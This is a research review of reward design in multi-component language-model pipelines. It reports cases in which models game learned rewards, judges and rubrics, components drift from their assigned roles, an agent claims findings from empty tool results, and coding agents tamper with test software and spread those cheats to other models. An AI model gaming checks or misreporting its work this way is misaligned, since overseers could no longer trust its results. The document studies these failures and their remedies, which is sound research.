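The experiment includes something missing from the Optimas paper, a test that steadily raises the pressure on learned local rewards. The table shows how often the final answer was right on four sets of problems:

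| Candidates per stage | NL4Opt (100 problems) | IndustryOR (100) | NLP4LP (65) | ComplexOR (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 9% | 9% | 11% |
| 16 | 47% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 32 | 50% | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| 48 | 52% | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| 48, chosen at random | 39% | 11% | 9% | 11% |

Accuracy never falls as the number of candidates grows. Choosing the best of 48 allows a KL divergence of up to 2.89 nats at each stage, compared with 0.43 for one of Optimas's default prompt searches. This result is encouraging, but Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 samples, and accuracy could start to fall well beyond 48. The differences between 16 and 48 candidates are also only two to five problems per set.

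Training the reward models on the pipeline's own results explains only part of the gain. With 32 candidates, the original models, which were not trained on this pipeline, reached 44% on NL4Opt, and the adapted ones reached 50%. On ComplexOR, the adapted models did slightly worse. They also gave no benefit on NL4Opt when the system could read error messages and retry once. It then scored 53% without a reward model and 52% with the adapted ones.

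The most reliable result comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because Fan and colleagues tested on 1,319 of them. Accuracy was 92.7% without reward models, 94.5% with a reward for the solution plan only, 93.1% with a reward for the code only, and 96.3% with both. With both rewards, the system solved about 47 more problems than with none, far more than chance would explain. Fan and colleagues didn't test unadapted reward models on GSM8K, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depended on adapting the reward models to the pipeline.

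*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) scored every message in a team of language models. It estimated a message's value by continuing the conversation from it several times and averaging the final results. It then trained the reward model on comparisons between messages that followed the same conversation, much as Optimas did.

The team used the scores to guide a tree search, which tries several messages at each step and spends more effort on the promising ones. The table compares this with scoring only complete answers. Both reward models have 7 billion parameters, and the team members have 1.5 billion:

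| | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 47.2% | 31.0% | 48.4% | 32.5% |
| Search, no learned reward | 62.5% | 42.5% | 60.5% | 36.5% |
| Search, complete answers scored | 68.4% | 46.2% | 67.1% | 41.4% |
| Search, every message scored | 82.9% | 51.8% | 75.2% | 45.5% |

Scoring every message gave the best result on all four tasks. Some of the benefit comes from using a reward model much larger than the models it guides. With reward models of 1.5 billion parameters, scoring every message was better by only 2 to 3 points. When the system instead generated five complete answers and used the rewards to weight a vote, the smaller message-level reward did no better than the one for complete answers. Local rewards seem to help most when the system has intermediate choices to make.

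Yazdani and colleagues' reward model did 2.2 to 5.5 points worse when it was given only the messages that the current team member had sent or received. Optimas's local rewards are similarly limited, since each is based on only one component's input and output. Yazdani and colleagues also tested reward models on datasets other than the ones used for training, such as MATH for a model trained on GSM8K. These kept 54% to 59% of the improvement over search without a learned reward. A reward that is outdated or used on a different task can therefore still be useful, at least when the tasks are related.

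### Other ways to divide the credit

Optimas learns local rewards and hopes that they align with the global one. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, build a form of alignment into the model. Each agent has a learned value $Q_i$ for each action, and a network combines these into a predicted value for the whole team, $Q_{\text{tot}}$, under the condition

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

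Raising one agent's value can then never lower the team's predicted value, so if every agent picks its own best action, the team gets the best predicted result. This doesn't guarantee the best real result, because $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is a learned estimate. The condition also prevents $Q_{\text{tot}}$ from representing some kinds of teamwork, such as the earlier example with two formats, where B is the better choice for one component only if the other uses it too.

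Jiang and colleagues use these values to decide which agents should communicate. Their system scored 20.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, compared with 19.2% for two widely used agent frameworks. This small gain comes from changing which agents communicate, not from improving any agent's work.

Other methods calculate each agent's contribution without learning a reward model. *COSAC* (2026) trained four small language models that answer science questions in turn. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the right answer, COSAC's final score was 0.910, compared with 0.838 for training on a shared reward. When the reward depended on individual answers, training on the shared reward scored slightly higher at the end. The test used only ten questions. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* found that nine agents learned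 faster from their individual contributions than from a shared reward, and proved that such signals can help only by reducing noise.

Assigning credit to individual agents may not always be worth the effort. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on the same collective signal, and cites earlier work in which training agents only on a team reward matched more elaborate methods in the strategy game StarCraft. There is also little research on assigning credit to single messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) catalogued 84 works on teams of language models and related topics, and found only two that assign a training signal to individual messages.

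## Recorded cases of components gaming a learned score

Most recorded cases of reward hacking come from systems that resemble a pipeline tuned with local rewards but differ from it in important ways. Some reward each step of a single model's work, some use a language model as a judge, and some add several rewards together. These cases are good evidence of what optimisers can exploit, but they don't reliably show how often reward hacking happens, because researchers are more likely to write up a training run that went wrong than one that didn't.

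### An agent rewarded for each action

The recorded case closest to a local reward is in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025). The paper trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to play ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The learned score was a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a task instead of only the result. Choudhury ran the agent 10,000 times and trained the reward model to predict, for each action in each situation, the average outcome of the runs that took that action.

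Like a local reward, this model predicts the outcome of the whole task from one output. But the same agent takes every action, so training it also changes what happens before and after the scored action. The reward also learns average results rather than which of two outputs won, which avoids the distortion that win-or-lose labels can introduce.

The agent still over-optimised the reward. Choudhury used an online form of DPO, which keeps sampling new responses and uses the reward to choose which to prefer. After 400 training steps the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the average process reward on validation tasks kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping to detect the problem, but all of their scores rose too.

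Retraining the reward worked better. Success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8% and 88.1%, over three rounds, each with fresh runs, a new reward model and more training. Testing the whole system would also have helped. If results were independent, a 20-question gate like the one in Optimas would accept a single update that lowered success from 82% to 70% only about 14% of the time. It would be less useful against a decline spread over many small updates, since each could pass by luck.

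### Adding up the scores of many steps

A process reward can also fail because of how training combines its scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human labels of whether each step in a maths solution was correct. Using it to pick the best of 1,024 answers from another model raised accuracy on the MATH dataset from 42.4% to 62.6%. But when they used it for reinforcement learning, with the scores combined in the standard way, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the trained model's average score on five maths tests was about 30, down from 39.5 before training.

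Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones:

$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t} r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$ and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a model plans its solution in two steps and then makes a mistake while carrying it out. With $\gamma = 1$, and leaving out the baseline that training subtracts, the credits are:

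| Step | Reward | Summed credit | Min-form credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| More planning | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Correct calculation | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Wrong conclusion | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The reward model correctly gives both wrong steps negative scores, but the summed credit encourages the planning and discourages the correct calculation. The model being trained could get a higher total by never attempting a solution, because ten planning steps worth 0.8 each would total 8. It learned to do something similar in training, where one response listed seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never worked out its value.

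Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest reward. If step $w$ has the lowest reward of the $n$ steps, then

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the mistake now gets the same negative credit, and extra planning can't offset it. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues report an average score of 49.3 for the best saved model, but the five scores they list average 48.3. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right also averaged 48.3.

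Around step 270, accuracy fell sharply while the process reward rose. This happened in every experiment that relied on the process reward alone. The model had started to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model's score for a step does not depend on whether anything follows it, so these harmless openings scored high. Min-form credit does not prevent this and may contribute to it, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

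Supplying reference answers for a tenth of the training problems kept training stable and raised the average score across five tests to 53.3. Nearly all the improvement came from one 40-question test, and the average of the other four rose by about 0.6 points. The stability is therefore better evidence for this remedy than the higher score is.

The model also exploited the rules around the reward. The software treated a blank line as the end of a step, and one version of the training penalised responses with more steps. The model stopped leaving blank lines, so its whole solution counted as one step. In another run, which doubled the weight on the process reward, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from repetitive responses helped little, because the model switched to near-synonyms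 that the repetition measure missed.

Optimas never adds up the rewards of different components, so it can't have the summing failure. That failure could occur if an engineer trained several components together on the total of their local rewards, or rewarded a search component for every search it made. The "Thank you." failure is more relevant to Optimas, since a local reward also scores an output before later components have used it. But local rewards are learned from final results, so comparisons that included empty or irrelevant outputs would show that such outputs lead to bad answers. Human labels of whether a step is correct don't record how the step affects the final answer.

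Process rewards may commonly be more useful for selecting responses than for training models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude that these rewards often help with selection but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning, where noisier scores may lead to severe reward hacking.

### Writers and judges

Many systems use a language model as the judge, with no reward training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model rewrite college application essays while a second copy gave feedback and a score out of 10. Each of 23 essays went through five rounds of editing, with the model's weights fixed throughout. Three people then rated each version using the same criteria as the judge.

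With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings and stayed high in the last round, when the human ratings fell. The scores and the ratings both kept improving only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human ratings were rising by the end.

Another copy of GPT-3.5, which read each essay without the preceding conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the gap wasn't simply due to GPT-3.5 being a poor judge of essays. The gap appeared when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and became statistically insignificant when one saw more than the other. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. Optimas's local rewards don't read any such history, so this failure shouldn't affect them, but it could affect a system in which a component and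 its critic share a conversation.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts. The model answered school maths problems and judged its answers without a reference, and Zhou used DPO to train it on those judgements. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy barely changed, so training on the judge's verdicts caused the gap to widen in the first experiment.

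The new wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Three model families, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These answers contained no obvious tricks. They were neatly set out and shorter than the wrong answers the judge had accepted before, but their arithmetic was wrong. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning against judges of maths answers produced ordinary wrong solutions.

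Zhou's main result is close to a worst case. A judge that accepts every answer overstates accuracy by the share of wrong answers, which is the largest gap possible. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. When the model could write out its reasoning, it started with 83.6% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was 8.6 points.

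The most effective fix was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. The fix also worked as a training reward. It requires a judge that can solve the problems, which this one could do about 93% of the time when the model's answer was wrong. In the HotpotQA pipeline, the fix would suit the answer generator, because each question has a right answer. It would not suit the hint generator, because many hints can be useful and a judge could not grade one by checking whether it matched its own.

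Other judge exploits are much cruder. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge wrote very long replies, kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said, copied recent lines word for word, and put alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of this but led to new exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to fool with the same replies, but the model hadn't been trained against Claude, so the test doesn't show whether Claude would still have been harder to fool if it had been.

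### Prompts that spell out the exploit

Prompt search has produced similar failures in commercial use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that checked contracts for clauses that broke company policy. A language model judged whether the system's explanations matched those of human reviewers, and other language models rewrote the system's prompt in response to its failures. One new prompt made the system open every explanation with a set passage full of terms that tended to score well with the judge. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding bad clauses.

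Optimisation runs in this project typically lasted about five rounds, so the search didn't need many attempts. A prompt writer that reads the judge's verdicts can use them to match the judge's preferences, rather than discovering those preferences by sampling. The bounds on KL divergence for choosing the best of a few prompts don't cover this use of feedback.

This case carries over fairly well to Optimas, which also searches for prompts using a score that may depend on wording. A local reward would be less likely to favour set phrases because it is trained on final results, though it could still favour a phrase that happened to occur in successful outputs. If the global reward measured how well the system found bad clauses, the validation gate would also usually reject a prompt that exploited such phrases. But a gate that tests only a few examples would still accept many changes that have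 no real effect.

In another of Wahi's examples, the learned score wasn't at fault. An optimiser was rewriting the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5, to make its ratings match reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the whole marking guide with a placeholder. The model's output then contained no ratings, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 every time. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the model's own scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt.

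Optimas's gate could have the same problem. If a pipeline supplies a default answer whenever a component fails, and that default scores better than the component's real output, the global reward rises when the component fails. An engineer would notice only by inspecting the outputs or counting failures separately.

Wahi's figures come from single runs on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so they don't reliably estimate how large the effects usually are. Outsiders can't check the figures because the data is private. The descriptions are still specific enough to be useful as warnings.

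An advantage of prompts is that people can read them. Biddulph and Carroll applied GEPA to tasks whose rewards contained loopholes. The optimised prompts described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those descriptions before using the prompts made the model behave better while keeping the legitimate improvements. An engineer could edit the prompts in the HotpotQA pipeline in the same way, but not the trained weights in the Amazon system.

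Reading the prompt helps only if someone recognises the exploit, and an instruction to begin each explanation with standard terms looks like a sensible style rule. One of Optimas's own prompts includes an instruction to limit length, which is equally ambiguous because brevity raises F1 whether or not it helps the reader. A more reliable check would be to delete a doubtful instruction and measure the effect on something other than the score used to select it.

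### Checklists that leave things out

For tasks without a single right answer, engineers often score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model marks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubric scores as the reward to train models on medical and scientific questions. They then compared those scores with the scores given by three stronger judges from different model families.

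With a weak marker, the training score rose a lot but the stronger judges' marks did not rise with it. The weak marker gave credit to responses that met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or touched on roughly the right topic. For example, if a criterion required a drug's name and dose, the marker might accept the name alone. The model exploited these errors more as training went on. Better markers greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

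The rubric itself caused a different failure. Even strong markers preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model. Training had made responses more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. One would expect this if most criteria reward including particular content and few penalise errors or padding.

In a pipeline tuned with local rewards, a weak marker is like an inaccurate local reward, and an incomplete rubric is like a global reward that omits part of the intended goal. The comparison is inexact because Mahmoud and colleagues trained a single model on its complete responses.

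Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no marker. They calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to text, and it detected when the model trained with a weak marker had stopped improving.

### Tool calls that serve no purpose

A score can also reward a system for performing a step without using its result. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied research agents that answer questions by calling search tools. Training rewarded the agents for correctly formatted calls and right final answers, but not for using what the tools returned.

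When Ma and colleagues trained an existing agent design with a larger set of tools, web search accounted for 94.6% of its tool calls and the browser, which opens pages and extracts details, for only 3.2%. Its average F1 over seven sets of questions was 52.6, slightly below the 53.9 of the agent with fewer tools. In another test, they replaced the text a tool returned with the single word "content", and the agent carried on as if it had found the information it needed. They describe this as typical but give only one example.

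This is weaker evidence of reward hacking than the earlier cases, because Ma and colleagues don't show the training reward rising while performance falls. Relying on web search may also be reasonable if the results usually contain the answer. The "content" example is more worrying, because an agent that claims to have found something in an empty result isn't using its evidence.

Their remedy requires the agent to say whether each result was useful and to cite the passages it relied on. During training, they sometimes swap the cited passages for irrelevant text and reward the agent if it becomes less confident that the result was useful. This agent averaged 57.2 and beat the other agent with the larger set of tools on all seven sets. But it had also first learned from example runs by GPT-5, so the new rewards may not explain the whole difference.

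The HotpotQA pipeline always calls its retriever, so no component can earn a reward just by deciding to search. But the answer generator could ignore the passages and hints and answer from memory with the same F1. An engineer could use the swap test here too, replacing the hints with unrelated text to see whether the answers change.

### Adding a second reward

Combining accurate rewards can still make a model perform worse. In Li and colleagues' experiment, adding a reward for brevity cut the share of maths problems solved to 22.0%, compared with 63.4% when the model was trained on correctness alone. Its responses shrank to an average of 9 tokens, just enough for a bare guess.

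The model was maximising the reward it had been given. Suppose a full attempt at a problem is right 60% of the time but always too long to earn the reward for brevity. A full attempt then earns 0.6 on average, while a bare guess always earns at least 1.

Giving brevity less weight did not fix this. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the full attempt earns 0.54 and a wrong guess only 0.1, but the model trained with these weights still solved only 21.3% of problems. The smaller weight makes no difference on hard questions because the reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares several responses to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If all eight responses are wrong and one is short, the short one earns 0.1 and the others 0. After the division, the short one is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, as it would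 be with a weight of 0.5.

Flawed second rewards did even more damage. When Li and colleagues gave a point for any negative answer, the model made all its answers negative and solved 4.1% of the problems, only about 5% of which had negative answers. In a programming task, a smaller model got a point for any program that finished within 3 milliseconds. It learned to write programs that exited almost immediately and solved none of the problems, compared with 32.5% when it was rewarded only for passing the tests.

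Li and colleagues' remedy gives a wrong response no credit, a correct but long one 0.5, and a correct and short one 1. To decide which reward should come first, they train briefly on each one alone and choose the one that moves the model least. In the maths experiments, the second reward moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did. The rule worked in every test, but it could also select a reward that moves the model very little because the model can hardly learn from it. An engineer who knows which goal matters most is therefore better off putting that goal first.

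These rewards were simple rules, not learned models, and Optimas gives each component only one local reward. The problem would arise if an engineer added a term for cost or speed. A small weight on that term would work as intended in prompt search, which compares plain averages, but might not in reinforcement learning that rescales rewards within each group.

### What the optimisers exploited

Most of the exploited scores rewarded a visible sign of good work, such as a plan, an approved term, a tidy calculation or a mention of the right topic. These signs are often reliable in ordinary outputs, but not once an optimiser learns to produce them without doing the work. A local reward trained on ordinary outputs has the same weakness.

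In other cases, such as the summed credits, the blank-line rule and the rescaled weights, the scoring model was accurate and the fault lay in how the software used its scores. High ranking accuracy would not have ruled out these failures, so engineers need to test the complete optimisation procedure as well as the reward model.

Training the model's weights produced the strangest exploits, including birthday greetings in reply to maths problems. The original model would almost never write these, but reinforcement learning can make a rare output the usual one. Prompt search found exploits that could be expressed in an instruction, sometimes within a few rounds. Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, whereas a misleading explanation produced while refining a single answer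 may affect only that answer.

Selection among outputs was the safest method in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where the same reward improved best-of-1,024 sampling but ruined reinforcement learning. However, Zhou found that best-of-*n* selection also inflated a judge's verdicts in programming and competition maths, without any training. Selection can only choose from what the model already writes, which often includes plausible wrong answers but may not include a reply of "Happy Birthday." even in a thousand samples.

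## Failures that the whole-system score does not reveal

A local reward that perfectly predicts the global reward can still steer a system away from what its designers want, because it reproduces every flaw in the global reward. It gives high scores to anything that raises the global reward, even one component doing another's job. The validation gate also relies on the global reward, so it tends to accept these changes too. Most of the experimental evidence comes from systems trained without local rewards, but the problem lies in the global reward, which Optimas also uses.

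### Copying the flaws of the global reward

Suppose the expected global reward is the intended goal, $\bar{G}$, plus an error, $\bar{e}$. Under the noise model in Theorem 4.1, the ideal local reward is then

$$r_k(x_k, y) = \alpha\,\bar{G}(x, y) + \alpha\,\bar{e}(x, y) + c(x).$$

In this formula, the error has the same weight as the goal. Collecting more comparisons brings a learned reward closer to the formula, so the reward reproduces the error more accurately.

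In the earlier example, the correct reply "She was born on 7 March 1950" has a lower F1 than the wrong reply "7 March 1960". If one hint leads the answer generator to the correct reply and another leads it to the wrong one, an aligned local reward must score the misleading hint higher. A local reward that matches F1 less accurately might rank the two hints correctly by chance.

In a milder case, Optimas learned a preference for short outputs, which led to a prompt that limited length. Wu and colleagues present this as a strength because it shows that local rewards learn "interpretable directions" for improving the system. They also suggest looking for such preferences by altering a component's outputs and watching how the local reward changes. An engineer can test a shortened output this way without running the system, which is an advantage over having only a final score.

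Their reading is reasonable for HotpotQA, where most reference answers are only a few words long and full sentences lose F1 even when they are correct. But it makes the gain in F1 harder to interpret. Trimming "She was born on 7 March 1950" to "7 March 1950" raises F1 from 0.60 to 1.00. If 42 of the 100 test answers changed like this, the average would rise by 16.8 points, about as much as Optimas gained, without the system answering any more questions correctly. Some of the gain probably does come from better answers, but F1 alone can't show how much.

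A short answer may also leave out a caveat or source that the reader needed, and a short hint may leave out a fact that matters on unusual questions. Neither omission lowers F1 unless it changes the words of the final answer.

In their ethics statement, Wu and colleagues argue that aligning local rewards with global performance makes harmful behaviour less likely. This holds only for harms that lower the global reward. They also point out that designers could build fairness or safety into the objective. This is a better argument, because alignment would then carry those aims to every component. An engineer who has kept the final answers from earlier comparisons can change the objective without many new runs, by scoring those answers again with a better measure and retraining the local rewards on the new labels.

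### Components that stop doing their jobs

*Role drift* occurs when a component stops doing its assigned job while the system's final score holds or improves. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, observed it in two small systems that they trained by reinforcement learning, with the correctness of the final answer as the only reward.

The first system answers yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. One language model writes a search query, a fixed search tool fetches a passage, and a second model, the Reader, answers from the passage. Both models have 3 billion parameters. To test whether the Reader used the passage, Cao and colleagues replaced it with one that implied the opposite answer. For example, one question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, but the altered passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada, so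 a Reader that relies on the passage should switch from yes to no.

At the start of training, the Reader gave the answer implied by the altered passage 86% of the time, but later it did so only 54% of the time. A Reader that ignored its passages would score 50.6% on this test. Over the same period, the system's accuracy on the normal questions rose. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the unreliable search tool. Some passages are unhelpful or misleading, so answering from memory is often safer, and the same answer gets the same reward whether it comes from memory or from the passage.

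In the other system, a Decomposer with 7 billion parameters splits a hard question into simpler ones, and a Solver with only 0.5 billion answers them in order. The Decomposer has access to the supporting passages, but it is meant to write abstract sub-questions, with a marker such as "#1" in place of an earlier answer. Cao and colleagues counted the sub-questions that contained an answer the Solver was supposed to find.

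That share rose from 14% to 60%, and it tripled within a single pass through the data. One question was which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The Decomposer's first sub-question was, correctly, where Imperial, Texas, is. Its next two sub-questions named Pecos County, so the Solver no longer needed its own answer to the first. The Solver still had to find the neighbouring county, so a planted answer doesn't always reveal the final one.

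Whether drift is harmful depends on why the designers divided up the work. A Reader that answers from memory will be wrong when the facts change, even if someone has updated the documents. If the Decomposer has to solve each step before writing the next question, the designers can't hand the steps to cheaper models, and an auditor can't tell from the Solver's answers how the system reached its conclusion. But if the designers care only about accuracy on questions like those in training, they may want a strong model to help a weak one.

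### A penalty for leaving the role

Cao and colleagues' remedy, *Role Anchor*, preserves the effect of the instructions that describe a component's job. Let $p_{\text{role}}(v \mid h)$ be the probability that the model writes the token $v$ after the text $h$ when its prompt describes the role. Let $p_{\text{neutral}}(v \mid h)$ be the same probability with a neutral prompt that leaves out the role's restrictions. For a model with weights $\theta$, they define

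$$u_\theta(h, v) = \log \frac{p_{\text{role}}(v \mid h)}{p_{\text{neutral}}(v \mid h)}.$$

This is positive if the role prompt makes the token more likely. They take the model's five most probable tokens and subtract the average of $u_\theta$ over them, which gives $\bar{u}_\theta$. The penalty compares this with the same quantity in a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

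$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{role}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{5}\sum_{v}\big(\bar{u}_\theta(h, v) - \bar{u}_{\text{ref}}(h, v)\big)^2\right].$$

Training then maximises the expected final reward minus $\lambda$ times the penalty summed over the components with roles. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the components closer to their original response to the role prompt.

Suppose the Decomposer has only two choices for the next token, the abstract marker or a planted answer. The table shows how often it would plant the answer under each prompt:

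| | Plants answer, role prompt | Plants answer, neutral prompt | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| Role prompt loses its effect | 90% | 90% | 0.48 |
| Both change, prompt keeps its effect | 50% | 80% | 0 |

The penalty detects the change in the middle row but not the change in the last row, where the Decomposer plants answers more than twice as often as before. The odds against planting are still four times higher with the role prompt than without it, so the role counts as intact under the formula. Role Anchor therefore limits one cause of drift but does not directly measure whether a component does its job.

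In the experiments it worked better than this example might suggest. The figures are averages over three runs, near the end of training:

| System | Measure | Final reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read | Accuracy | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Search and read | Follows the altered passage | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Search and read | Accuracy with an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |
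| Split and solve | Accuracy | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Split and solve | Sub-questions with a planted answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |
| Split and solve | Accuracy with no passages | 5.0% | 8.0% |

The penalty kept both components close to their original behaviour but lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points in one system and 25.3 in the other.

The drifted Reader still used the retrieved passages, since its accuracy fell from 44.7% to 18.7% when it was given unrelated ones. Cao and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe retrieval as irrelevant to a drifted Reader. Both versions of the system also did worse on the normal questions than guessing yes or no would, probably because the Reader is prompted to say when the passages don't support an answer. Part of the drifted Reader's gain may come from declining fewer questions.

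### How much of the improvement was drift

Before reinforcement learning, the system with the Decomposer was right 24.0% of the time. Training on the final reward alone added 31.0 percentage points, and training with Role Anchor added 5.7. Cao and colleagues report that 86% of the gain was lost with Role Anchor (±19 percentage points across runs). The average accuracies give a loss of 82%, so the published figure is probably the mean of the percentages calculated separately for the three runs.

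They interpret this as the share of the improvement that depended on breaking the role. It may be an overestimate, because the penalty could also have blocked useful learning. When they varied the penalty's strength, the highest value of $\lambda$ allowed the least planting, but accuracy was lower at middle values. If accuracy depended only on how much planting the penalty prevented, it should have kept falling as $\lambda$ rose. The highest setting also scored 35% in that test, compared with 29.7% in the main experiment. With the other figures unchanged, that would mean a loss of about 65% of the gain. Cao and colleagues also chose an unusually weak Solver, partly to increase the pressure to drift. Drift still appears to account for most of the gain in this system, but the exact share is uncertain.

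They also argue that Role Anchor redirects learning instead of suppressing it. The average cosine similarity between successive updates to the Decomposer's weights was 0.36 without the penalty and 0.07 with it, which means that with the penalty each update's direction was almost unrelated to the last. This shows that the penalty removed the consistent movement towards planting. But a model that had almost stopped learning would look much the same, and the small gain in accuracy fits that explanation too.

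A weak penalty on the Reader did not appear to reduce accuracy. With $\lambda$ at 0.02, accuracy was 41%, compared with 34% without a penalty in the same test, and the Reader followed altered passages 90% of the time. However, the system without a penalty reached 44.7% in the main experiment, so the apparent improvement may only reflect an unusually poor baseline. The test set is also small, with 176 questions.

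Role Anchor adds about a fifth to training time and needs trainable weights, access to token probabilities and a frozen copy of the model. It can't protect the HotpotQA pipeline in Optimas, where the optimiser rewrites the prompts of a model that runs on OpenAI's servers. It could in principle protect the two small models in the Amazon system, but an engineer would first need to check that each role prompt changes behaviour in the intended way, because the safeguard depends on that effect. The effect was fairly small in Cao and colleagues' check, where the Decomposer planted answers in 13% of sub-questions with the role prompt and 21% without it.

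### Why local rewards would not prevent drift

Cao and colleagues trained on a final reward without local rewards, but their result is still relevant because an aligned local reward ranks outputs by the same final score. Nobody appears to have tested Optimas for role drift.

Suppose Optimas collected comparisons for the Decomposer by pairing a set of abstract sub-questions with a set that contained planted answers. If the Solver succeeded 30% of the time with the abstract set and 55% with the planted one, as the two trained systems did, the planted set would win 74% of the single-run comparisons that didn't tie. The local reward would learn from these labels that good sub-questions contain answers. An engineer who measured its ranking accuracy would find it high and conclude that the reward was working.

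Similarly, the hint generator in the HotpotQA pipeline could write the final answer as its hint, leaving the answer generator to copy it. F1 would stay the same or rise, and the validation gate would keep the change if F1 rose on the 20 validation questions.

Prompt search may be less likely to find such shortcuts than ten passes of reinforcement learning, and an engineer could read the resulting prompt. Local rewards also make it easier to check for a risk of drift before tuning begins. An engineer could give the hint generator's reward model two hints that differ only in whether they state the answer, and compare the scores. A large difference would indicate that risk. But the engineer has to think of the test without any clue from the final score.

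### Exploits that spread between agents

Role drift starts inside one component, but a way of cheating the final score can also spread from one component to another, even if only one of them learned it in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models that write programs. An automatic test suite decided whether each program passed, but a program could tamper with the test software to make it report success. A second, stricter checker ran the programs separately and compared their answers directly.

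Hu and colleagues counted a program as a confirmed cheat only if it contained a known way of interfering, passed the normal tests and failed the strict checker. They read 400 of these programs, and all were cheats. The count leaves out other exploits, such as storing the expected answers.

The researchers deliberately created the cheating agents. They first trained open models on invented documents about the test software, including its weaknesses, and then used reinforcement learning with the normal tests as the reward. Agents trained with only one of these steps passed on almost nothing. The study therefore shows what can happen once a cheating agent exists, not how often ordinary training produces one.

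Other models then received a few of the cheating agent's passing programs as examples, all from different tasks. With ten examples from an agent based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%, and several smaller open models hardly ever cheated. A model needs skill to make a copied cheat work, so a low rate doesn't always mean that it was unwilling to cheat.

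How often models copied a cheat also depended on what it looked like. The Qwen agent's cheats looked like ordinary supporting code for tests. Another agent, based on Google's Gemma, wrote cheats that looked out of place, and most of the models that copied cheats copied these much less often than the Qwen agent's.

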